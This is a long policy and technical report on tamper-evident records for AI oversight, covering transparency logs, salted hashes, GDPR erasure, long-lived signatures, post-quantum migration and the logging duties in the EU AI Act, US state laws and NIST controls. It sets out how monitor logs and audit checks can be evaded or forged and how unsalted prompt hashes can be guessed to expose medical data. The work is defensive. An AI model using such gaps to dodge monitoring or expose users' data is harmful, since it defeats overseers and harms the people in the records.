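Each attempt includes a hash of the prompt, so a regulator could still check for omissions by sending its own test requests and looking for their hashes in the log. If the provider omits 1% of requests at random, a regulator that sends 300 test requests has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one omission. This assumes that the provider can't recognise the tests. A provider that omits only its failures would pass unless a test request triggered a failure.

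### What needs an inspector or a whistleblower

How well a regulator can detect an omission depends mainly on whether anything outside the provider's control recorded the event:

| What is missing | How to detect it | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| A record that the provider logged and later removed | Compare the log with an earlier checkpoint | Yes |
| Part of a log that the provider handed over | Compare the number of entries with the checkpoint | Yes |
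| A decision that a crash erased | Ask customers for their signed receipts | Yes, if customers keep them |
| An action that an outsider also recorded | Compare the two records | Yes, if the outsider shares its record |
| An action on an attested server | Require software that logs before it acts | In prototypes such as CORDE |
| Activity on servers outside the attested system | Inspect buildings, equipment and accounts | Only with inspection |
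| An incident that staff chose not to report | Interview staff, search internal messages, protect whistleblowers | Only with inspection or whistleblowers |

Many serious incidents belong in the last row. Someone may be harmed days after following a model's advice, and the provider may learn of it from a phone call. The provider then files an incident report only if an employee decides that the harm is serious enough, and no log or TEE can force that decision.

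The regulator can rely less on that judgement by defining some incidents so that software can recognise them. For example, the rule could cover every answer that the monitor scored as dangerous but the server sent anyway. An attested server could log those answers automatically, and the regulator could compare the log with customers' complaints.

A transparency log also strengthens a whistleblower's evidence. Suppose an employee gives the regulator the missing report on incident C. If the regulator has the full log up to the end of November, it can show that the log doesn't include the report. The provider can't add the report later and claim to have filed it on time.

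## Keeping records confidential and checkable for years

An append-only log helps a regulator because nobody can remove an entry, but that also makes it a bad place for personal data. A safety monitor's records cover people's prompts, which may mention illnesses or crimes, and incident reports may name victims. European law often gives these people a right to have their data erased, but a provider that publishes a log can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

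The usual way to keep logged records confidential is to log only their hashes and store the contents elsewhere. This works for a long audit report but can fail for a prompt.

### How a hash can reveal a prompt

Although a hash function can't be run backwards, anyone can hash a guess at the input and compare the results. Kamimura's August draft on refusal records requires a hash of every prompt but doesn't require adding a secret value before hashing, so anyone who has the record can test guesses at the prompt. In the draft's own sample record, the prompt hash begins 7f83b165, as does the SHA-256 hash of "Hello World!". The hash for the attached image matches that of the word "test", and the hash for the user matches that of an empty string.

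Those values are only placeholders, but real prompts can be almost as easy to guess. Suppose a clinic's software fills in a template and sends this to the provider's model:

```
Patient born 14 March 1987, diagnosis B20. Draft a letter.
```

B20 is the medical code for HIV disease. A century has about 36,500 birth dates, and the US version of the code list has roughly 70,000 codes, so the template allows about 2.6 billion prompts. One modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second. An employer who knew the template and a worker's birth date would need only about 70,000 guesses.

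Kamimura acknowledges this kind of attack and suggests access controls, query limits and shorter retention. These can protect a private log, but they do nothing once an outsider has a copy of the hashes.

### Salts and keyed hashes

The provider can prevent guessing by mixing a secret into the hash:

```
Plain hash     SHA-256(prompt)
Salted hash    SHA-256(salt || prompt)
Keyed hash     HMAC-SHA-256(key, prompt)
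```

For the clinic's prompt, the provider generates 32 random bytes, called a salt. It publishes a hash of the prompt and salt together, and stores both privately. The employer can guess the prompt but can't confirm the guess without the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. If the regulator investigates, the provider hands over the prompt and the salt, and the regulator hashes them together and compares the result with the log. The provider can't substitute a milder prompt, because the hash wouldn't match.

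Each record needs its own secret salt. Engineers may store the salt next to the hash out of habit, because password databases usually do, but a salt that an attacker can read slows guessing without stopping it.

A keyed hash uses the same secret key for every record (HMAC is the standard method), so the provider has less to store. But identical prompts then give identical hashes, and an auditor who needs the key to check one record can use it to test guesses against all of them. The provider could instead derive a separate salt for each record from one master key. It could then disclose a single salt but not erase one, since the master key can always recreate it. Random salts are therefore better for anything a person may ask to have erased.

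Salts also interfere with the spot check described earlier, in which a regulator sends test requests and looks for their hashes in the log. The server can solve this by returning the salt with each answer. The regulator, like any other customer, could then find its own prompts but nobody else's.

### Erasure under the GDPR

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. One exception applies when a law requires the company to keep the data, so a legal retention period can delay erasure.

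An operator can delete an entry's contents without damaging the log, because inclusion and consistency proofs need only the hashes. After the provider deletes the clinic's prompt and its salt, the log still shows that a record existed, but nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about what the prompt said.

Some systems instead publish encrypted records and delete the key, which engineers call crypto-shredding. This is weaker because the encrypted text survives and becomes readable again if somebody kept a copy of the key or later breaks the encryption.

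Either method counts as erasure only if the remaining data is no longer personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed a similar problem in its draft *Guidelines 02/2025* on blockchains, issued for consultation in April 2025. The EDPB generally regards a hash of personal data as personal data. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, and prefers designs that keep the contents elsewhere. Deleting those contents, along with any secret that links them to the chain, may make the remaining data anonymous. The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply.

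The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. It depends on whether a given recipient could reasonably identify the people it describes. The ruling probably helps someone who reads a log of salted hashes, but not the provider, which still has the salts.

These rules affect what an evaluator or provider should put in a SCITT statement. Birkholz and colleagues require a transparency service to keep signed statements available to auditors, so the service can't simply delete one that names a patient. The issuer should put a salted hash in the payload and keep names out of the header, where the issuer and subject fields are readable.

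A provider could also misuse the right to erasure by destroying an awkward record and claiming that a user had asked it to. Regulators can make this harder by requiring separate hashes for the personal and technical parts of each record, so that the date, the model's hash and the monitor's score survive when the personal part is deleted. The provider should also log a signed notice of each deletion with its legal ground, so that the regulator can ask to see a sample of the requests.

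### Who should be able to read the log?

Confidentiality always costs some outside scrutiny, but how much depends on the design:

| Design | What the public sees | What the public can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Public entries | Everything | Nothing is out of reach, but erasure is impossible in practice |
| Public salted hashes | The number of entries and when they appeared | Look for false or alarming entries |
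| Log open only to auditors | At most the checkpoints | Notice what the auditors miss |
| Public encrypted entries | The number, timing and size of entries | Read them, unless the encryption later fails |
| Selective disclosure | The fields that the provider reveals | Check the fields that it hides |

Certificate Transparency is the best-known example of a log with fully public entries. A certificate lists the host names it covers, so logging one for a server named after an unannounced product can reveal the product's name. Attackers also read the logs. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle et al., 2018) reports that scanners began to target new host names, created as bait, only minutes after their certificates appeared in the logs. To keep names private, RFC 9162 suggests wildcard certificates, which cover every name under a domain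 without listing them. Companies could also ask the certificate authority (CA) not to log a certificate, but that option ended in 2026.

The same openness was useful in December 2026, when Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting CAs that use a certain type of key. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, used the public logs to count the certificates that depended on such keys and found that they made up about 23% of all unexpired web certificates, close to Google's figure of 25%. Hurst didn't need any CA's permission, but could not have done the count from a log of salted hashes. An AI log could support similar research if each entry showed the model version and incident type in plain text and hid only the description.

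A log open only to auditors protects confidentiality well, and witnesses can still countersign its checkpoints, but the public then depends on the auditors' competence and independence. Restricting access also doesn't hide everything. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares a log with the storage systems around it may be able to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software.

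Selective disclosure, which the 2025 IETF standard RFC 9901 defines for signed JSON tokens, is more flexible. The issuer hashes each field with a separate salt and signs the list of hashes. The holder can later reveal any field by handing over its value and salt. An incident report could have a public date and severity, a description that only the regulator sees, and a victim's name that nobody sees without a court order. Deleting one salt and its value erases only that field. But a provider that is free to choose will reveal the fields that make it look good, so the rule should list the fields it must publish.

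### Signatures that outlive their keys

Suppose a court examines the evaluator's March 2026 statement in 2034. The evaluator's certificate has expired, and the evaluator may have closed. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signature can fail to verify after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid. Forgery is also possible, because someone who stole the old key in 2030 could have signed a different report and dated it March 2026.

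A timestamp from an independent authority can settle the date. RFC 3161, published in 2001, defines how this works:

1. The evaluator hashes its signed statement and sends the hash to the timestamp authority.
2. The authority adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a token.
3. The evaluator stores the token with the statement.

In 2034 the court checks the token's signature and confirms that the evaluator's certificate was valid at the time stated in the token. The authority never sees the statement, but the court has to trust the authority's clock and key.

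The key that signs a timestamp token will eventually expire too, so RFC 4998 (2007) describes how an archive can renew the evidence. Before the token's signature becomes unreliable, the archive hashes the token and gets a new timestamp signed with a stronger key. If the hash function is becoming weak, the archive has to rehash the original documents, together with their old timestamps, using a stronger function. It can group thousands of documents in a hash tree, so one timestamp covers them all.

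Renewal works only if it happens before the old method breaks. A new timestamp on a token that anyone could have forged shows only that the token existed on the day of renewal. The archive also can't rehash a document once its contents are erased, though nobody could check those contents anyway.

Evidence from remote attestation needs more care than a signed report, because checking it also requires the manufacturer's certificates, its revocation lists and the reference values. Manufacturers withdraw certificates, and their online services may not last ten years. The verifier should therefore save the certificates, lists and reference values with the evidence and its own result, and get a timestamp for the whole package on the day of the check.

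### Archiving closed logs

When a log operator shuts down, readers lose the server that supplied proofs, but anyone with a full copy of the log can compute the same proofs. Google keeps copies of many closed CT logs. In *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*, Valsorda (2025) argues that this arrangement can't last forever and proposes storing the logs at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library.

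Valsorda's prototype converts an old log into static tiles and packs them into zip files of about 16.8 million entries each. Each file includes the log's checkpoint and the hashes needed to check the file's contents against that checkpoint, so it can be verified separately. A small DigiCert log from 2018, with 90.8 million entries, took up 61.2 gibibytes in six files, or about 720 bytes per entry. At that rate, a log of 5,000 AI records a year would grow by less than 4 megabytes a year.

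The Internet Archive kept rejecting one of the six files, and Valsorda spent three or four days narrowing the problem down to a single tile without finding the cause. Before an operator closes, a regulator that relies on an archive should test whether it can get the data back. It should also settle any questions about personal data by then, since nobody can count on erasing an entry from an outside archive.

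### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Timestamps and archives mostly guard against slow decay, but a signature method can also fail suddenly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

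The US government had announced the discoveries three days earlier. The NSA, which protects the government's classified networks, and two other US offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name an algorithm either, and neither did NIST in its statement of 3 December, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

Outsiders have therefore had to infer what is weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, studied which algorithms the NSA told operators to look for and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256 and Ed25519, two of the most common signature methods. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting P-256 CA keys on 15 March 2027, which fits Valsorda's reading. Nobody with direct knowledge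 has publicly confirmed the weakness, and the resources an attack would need are unknown. But regulators should plan for the possibility, because P-256 and Ed25519 are widely used in transparency logs. The sample SCITT statement and receipt shown earlier both use ES256, a P-256 signature.

Someone who could forge a log's signature could issue a receipt for a statement the log never registered, or show a reader a false history without the operator's help. They couldn't alter an entry covered by a top hash the regulator already holds, because the tree depends on SHA-256, not on signatures. A simple precaution is therefore to save the latest checkpoint of every important log now and publish the top hash somewhere permanent, such as an official gazette.

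### Moving logs and witnesses to new signatures

Evaluators and the operators of logs and witnesses control the systems that hold their signing keys, so they can usually switch to a post-quantum method with a software update. SCITT's signing format records the algorithm in each header, and C2SP already recommends the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-44 for new witnesses. Sigstore has not yet switched.

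The new signatures are much larger, at 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44 compared with 64 for P-256. This hardly matters for AI logs, where ten witness signatures would add only 24 kilobytes to a checkpoint, but it matters a great deal on the web, where every new connection carries several signatures. Browser companies therefore plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates. The CA puts many certificates in one tree and signs the top hash, so a website can present a short inclusion proof instead of a large signature. Logging becomes part of issuing a certificate instead of a separate step. Google expects CAs to offer these certificates very early in 2027, and Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) describes a new CA that will issue them at scale. According to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026), Apple's rules require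 three cosignatures and limit validity to seven days.

Adding a new key doesn't help while readers still accept the old one. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key remains on the list of trusted keys. But if a regulator removes a log's old key too early, every receipt signed with it can no longer be verified. The operator should therefore issue fresh receipts with the new key before the regulator removes the old one.

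Rules can also lock in a weak method. In the US system for signing caller ID, ES256 is the only algorithm that every carrier must support. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 16 of the system's 19 root certificates use P-256 and that all 16 are valid until 2035 or later. A carrier can't simply get a certificate with a stronger key, because ES256 signatures require a P-256 key. AI rules should therefore refer to a maintained list of approved algorithms instead of naming one.

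### Keys fixed in chips

Attestation keys are harder to replace, because some depend on what the hardware can do:

| Key | Who can replace it |
|---|---|
| An evaluator's, log's or witness's key | Its owner, with a software update |
| A manufacturer's root certificate | The manufacturer, but every verifier must then update its list of trusted roots |
| A key that firmware derives from a secret in the chip, as with AMD SEV-SNP | The manufacturer, if the chip can run the new algorithm |
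| A key written into the chip at the factory, as in NVIDIA's GPUs | Nobody, short of replacing the chip |

Intel's standard TDX quotes are signed using the P-256 curve, while AMD's SEV-SNP reports and NVIDIA's GPU reports use the larger P-384. The NSA accepts P-384 for now, but a large quantum computer would break both curves. Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, an older method. Switching those TPMs to RSA-2048 makes signing much slower.

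Software can't fully make up for an old chip. A server could create an ML-DSA key inside its trusted execution environment (TEE) and have the hardware sign a certificate for it. But anyone who can forge the hardware's signature could also certify their own ML-DSA key.

A weak key in hardware may still be better than a strong one on a disk. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, P-256 is not the weakest point, but nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether it does.

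For AI oversight, the strength of the signature algorithm matters most when a neutral party holds the machines. Keeping the provider away from the hardware wouldn't help if the provider could calculate the signing key from the public certificate. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring evidence from two components that sign with different algorithms, so that breaking one algorithm wouldn't be enough to forge all the evidence.

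## What AI laws and audit rules require of records

Most current AI rules specify which records a company must keep and for how long. Few specify how an outsider could tell whether the company has changed those records, and hardly any mention remote attestation. The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging requirements.

### Logs under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI that is used as a safety component in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

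The provider in the regulator's case sells a general-purpose model, and these duties don't cover a model by itself. But if a software company uses the model to build a system that ranks job applicants, that company is the provider of a high-risk system. A recruitment firm that uses the system is its deployer.

The duty to create logs, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces with its new dates, is short. The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It has to record events that help to:

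- identify situations where the system presents a risk or has changed substantially since its conformity assessment;
- monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- monitor how the deployer is using it.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires the log to show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. It sets no such list for the ranking system, so the software company decides which events are relevant.

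Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* gives the rule for providers, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the matching rule for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the minimum.

The software company must keep documents much longer than logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists what it must keep available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market, including the technical documentation, the quality management records and the EU declaration of conformity.

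If the recruitment firm rejects an applicant in January and the applicant complains in September, both companies may have deleted the logs by then. The authority might have no record of how the system handled the application, though it could still read how the system was supposed to work.

*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu) requires a provider to give an authority access to logs only if the authority makes a "reasoned request" and the logs are under the provider's control. The provider would therefore learn what the authority was interested in before handing anything over, and a dishonest one could edit the logs first. These articles don't require the provider to give anyone a hash of the log before the request, so the authority couldn't tell whether the log had been edited after the request arrived.

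None of the five provisions (Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26(6)) mentions tamper evidence, independent verification of the logs or remote attestation. The software company could write its log to an ordinary text file and still satisfy the wording of Article 12. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but mainly against unauthorised third parties rather than a provider that alters its own records. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider also assesses the system's conformity itself before selling it.

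The Act does allow one outside check. The software company and the recruitment firm may each hold logs of the same system, so an authority could request both sets and compare them. It would have to request them within six months to be sure that both still existed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. The recruitment firm's log might show that a person approved every rejection, but not whether that person looked at any of the applications. This is a good argument about what investigators need, but it is less clear that the law requires more than the usual logs, since Article 12 requires the names of human reviewers only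 for biometric systems.

### Later dates, exemptions and new powers

The logging duties were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It left the text of the logging and access duties alone, but they now apply from these dates:

| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
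| Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to standards that weren't ready. The law firm Cooley explains that without the delay, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the benchmarks were finished.

A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So if the software company launches its ranking system in November 2027 and never redesigns it, a private recruitment firm could use it for years without the Act's logging duties applying.

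Some products will face lighter record-keeping rules. The European Union moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 12, don't apply directly. For other Annex I products, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. It may then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's duties to create, keep and hand over logs. This power doesn't cover the deployer's duty in Article 26.

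The same regulation gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group, though national authorities remain in charge in some sectors, such as law enforcement and finance. If the provider in the regulator's case runs its own chat app on its own model, the AI Office supervises the app. It can:

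- order the provider to give it access to the system and explain how it works;
- order the provider to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance;
- inspect the provider's premises, copy its records and question its staff;
- appoint independent experts and auditors.

A provider that obstructs an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. It can also be fined for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", which gives it a reason to disclose all its incident records. However, the threat of a fine doesn't help the AI Office discover a record that the provider has withheld.

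The retention order matters because the AI Office has five years to penalise an infringement, while the minimum retention period for logs is six months. An order can't bring back logs that the provider has already deleted, and an inspector can't tell from the order alone whether the provider has changed the log since receiving it. The AI Office could detect later changes by asking for a hash of the log on the day it issues the order.

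### What the two logging standards say about integrity

Two standards are meant to help companies comply with Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the ISO standard supplies the technical content, while the European document ties it to the Act. Only the European document could give companies a presumption of compliance, once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

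Neither could yet provide that presumption when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out to national standards bodies for comment. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards body, gives 27 July 2026 as the end of the comment stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body, names the international text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft.

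CEN, one of the European standards bodies, plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. That is about six months before the Annex III duties begin. The draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. The first published standard supporting the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes logging as part of the work that will follow.

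Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. Those three words decide how much ISO/IEC 24970 demands. The draft of November 2025, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), treats integrity as follows:

| Subject | What the draft says | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting integrity | The organisation shall identify its own requirements | Required, but the organisation sets the level |
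| Accuracy | Logs shall accurately represent the events they cover | Required |
| Lasting integrity | Entries should keep their integrity over time | Recommended |
| Times and order | Entries should have timestamps and follow the order of events where feasible | Recommended |
| Tampering | Logging can include checks that nobody has tampered with the data | Optional |
| Failures | The documentation shall say how the system handles them, such as a full log memory | Required where applicable |

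Under this wording, the software company could define its integrity requirement as a password on the log folder. It would comply with the standard even though any administrator with the password could rewrite the log. Witnesses, Merkle trees and outside copies of a hash would be optional.

The requirement about failures lets an auditor find out from the documentation whether the ranking system stops, overwrites old entries or carries on without a log when its storage fills up.

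The draft also lets the organisation's own governance rules determine who may read, write or delete logs, according to the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German engineering association. Third parties may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. These conditions are reasonable for a contractor, but they leave the company under scrutiny with the power to delete entries. An authority would have to rely on its rights under the Act instead.

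The European draft is more demanding in some respects. It has a separate clause on log protection, and if a system could cause irreversible harm, the company must keep its logs until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. For the rejected applicant, that could mean keeping the logs for well over six months.

CEN's draft also includes a definition of traceability, under which the logs should let an authority verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". This is the right goal, but the system's own logs can't achieve it alone. The authority would also need attestation of the loaded weights.

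The draft counts the absence of an expected change as an event. For example, if a safety monitor is supposed to report every minute, the system can log a missing report, but whoever writes the list of events has to include it.

The draft uses the ISO/IEC 27000 definition of "integrity", which covers both accuracy and completeness. A valid hash chain does not prove that a log is accurate or complete, so it does not establish integrity in this sense.

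### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

A provider that signs the Code agrees to keep documentation about each model, including old versions, for 10 years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can ask to see this documentation. The provider must also track serious incidents and keep records of them for at least five years. Its first report to the AI Office is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

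Under the Code's transparency chapter, signatories should protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". This wording covers a mistaken edit or a corrupted file, but not a deliberate change by the provider. Keeping a backup would probably be enough to comply.

The safety chapter calls for outside evaluators to test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. These tests give the AI Office a second source on how the model behaved when tested, but they don't show whether the provider later serves the same model.

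Under the Code's security appendix, signatories should use trusted execution environments (TEEs) with remote attestation, where appropriate, to protect unreleased weights from theft. The provider itself checks the attestation evidence to make sure that its weights go only to approved machines. A provider with such a system could send the same kind of evidence to a regulator, so the Code may make later oversight easier even though it does not call for it.

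### Audit laws in the US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish a safety framework and issue a report before releasing a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

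SB 53 requires developers to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require independent audits. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. The whistleblower protections are probably its most useful measure against missing records.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also had an unusually good rule on test records. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely, and SB 53 has no such rule.

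Illinois goes further on outside verification. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that SB 315 requires frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year. The law also governs access to the results, how long they are kept and what is published. The coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on the Illinois bill. Its article mentions no requirement for tamper-evident records or attestation.

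The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms that check a company's financial records. But a financial auditor can ask the company's bank to confirm a balance, while an AI auditor in Illinois may have only the developer's logs. An annual audit also covers a whole year, which gives a dishonest developer plenty of time to alter its logs. If the developer sent its auditor a checkpoint of the log every day, the auditor could at least tell whether anyone later changed the entries each checkpoint covered.

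The other new state laws prepare for audits instead of requiring them:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Asks a legislative commission to recommend how to license independent auditors |

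None of the three specifies what an AI developer must log. SB 813 seems best suited to fixing that, because its working groups could specify what evidence an auditor must collect. Registration under AB 1405 could keep out unqualified auditors, but it can't help a qualified auditor detect an edited file.

Good standards for evidence wouldn't solve every problem with audits, because a signed, logged and attested test result can still come from a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, and notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure.

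### The White House accord and chip location bills

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

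Those standards could affect records more than any of the state laws, because they would reach six of the most important companies. An internal control is a procedure a company uses to prevent or catch its own mistakes, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. A basic control for an AI company would be to give the outside auditor a signed checkpoint of the incident log every day. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignored the standards would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

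Bills on AI chips instead concern records of where the hardware is. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. As introduced, it gives the department 180 days after enactment to do so. Exporters would have to report chips that are found in the wrong place or show signs of tampering, and the department could keep a record of each chip's location and user.

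The introduced text specifies no technical standard and leaves the method to the Commerce Department. One way to check a chip's location is to time its response. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres round trip, even at the speed of light, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

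Like remote attestation, this test relies on a private key that never leaves the chip. If somebody copies the key to a machine near the server, that machine can respond in place of a chip on another continent. The test also doesn't show what the chip is running.

### Qualified electronic ledgers

Some of the strongest legal language on tamper evidence comes from outside AI law. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 revised the EU's rules on electronic identity and trust services, such as digital signatures that courts accept. It added the electronic ledger as a trust service, defining it as a sequence of records that ensures their integrity and the accuracy of their chronological order.

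A qualified electronic ledger has to meet stricter requirements:

- One or more qualified trust service providers must create and manage it.
- It must establish where each record came from.
- It must keep the records in a unique order in time.
- It must make any later change to the data immediately detectable.

In return, the law presumes that the records are intact and in the right order. Suppose the evaluator registers its March statement in a qualified ledger. If the model's provider later tells a court that somebody altered or backdated the entry, the provider has to produce evidence. With an ordinary log, the evaluator might need an expert to explain Merkle trees to the judge. The regulation still doesn't let a court reject an ordinary log as evidence solely for being electronic or unqualified.

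A transparency log could meet the technical requirements for integrity and order, but an AI provider couldn't declare its own log qualified. It would need a qualified trust service provider, which national authorities supervise and an accredited body audits at least every two years. This requirement gives the records some independence from the company they describe.

The regulation relies on supervision rather than the witnesses that transparency logs use. It doesn't mention split views, consistency proofs or public monitoring, so a regulator worried about a dishonest ledger operator should ask for witness signatures as well. The presumption also doesn't cover whether the ledger's records are true or complete.

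The logging provisions of the AI Act don't refer to these ledgers, but a contract or a later rule could. For single documents, qualified timestamps are a simpler option. EU law has presumed since 2016 that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the data attached to it is intact. A timestamp is better suited to an audit report than to a log, because it dates one document and doesn't show what other records exist.

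### NIST's audit-log controls

In the United States, the closest existing source of such requirements is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, and cloud companies that sell to them usually have to meet it through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. An AI provider with federal customers may therefore already follow SP 800-53's rules on logs.

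The catalogue groups controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a failure could cause. These are the most relevant ones:

| Control | What it requires | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Record what happened, when, where, who was involved and the outcome | All |
| AU-5 | Alert staff if logging fails, and take further action that the organisation has chosen | All |
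| AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | All |
| AU-9(2) | Store logs on a physically different system | High |
| AU-9(3) | Use cryptography to protect the integrity of logs | High |
| AU-10 | Provide irrefutable evidence that a person or process performed certain actions | High |
| AU-11 | Keep logs for a period that the organisation sets | All |

AU-9(3) comes closer than any other audit control in the catalogue to requiring tamper evidence. Signed hashes or a transparency log could satisfy it. It applies automatically only at the high baseline, but an agency can add it to a contract for a less sensitive system.

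The weak point of AU-9 is the word "unauthorised", because the organisation that runs the system decides who is authorised. The control therefore works well against an intruder or a rogue administrator but poorly against the organisation itself. If the AI provider's management tells an engineer to remove an incident from the log, the deletion may be authorised. Storing the logs on a different system, as AU-9(2) requires, doesn't help much if the provider owns both systems.

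An agency could close most of this gap by writing AU-9(3) into the contract, along with a duty to send the agency regular checkpoints.

AU-5 deals with accidental omissions better than the EU's Article 12 does, because it requires that someone be told when logging stops. The organisation may then shut the system down or let it run without a log. For a safety monitor, an agency should specify the shutdown.

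### Duties and properties

The table compares what each rule asks for. "Outside check" means that somebody other than the company examines its records or systems.

| Rule | How long to keep records | Tamper evidence | Outside check | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: logs | At least six months | No | Authorities can request access | No |
| EU AI Act: documentation | 10 years | No | Authorities can request access | No |
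| EU Code of Practice | 10 years for model documentation, five for incidents | Only protection from "unintended alterations" | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Where appropriate, to protect weights from theft |
| California SB 53 | Five years for redacted information | No | No audit duty | No |
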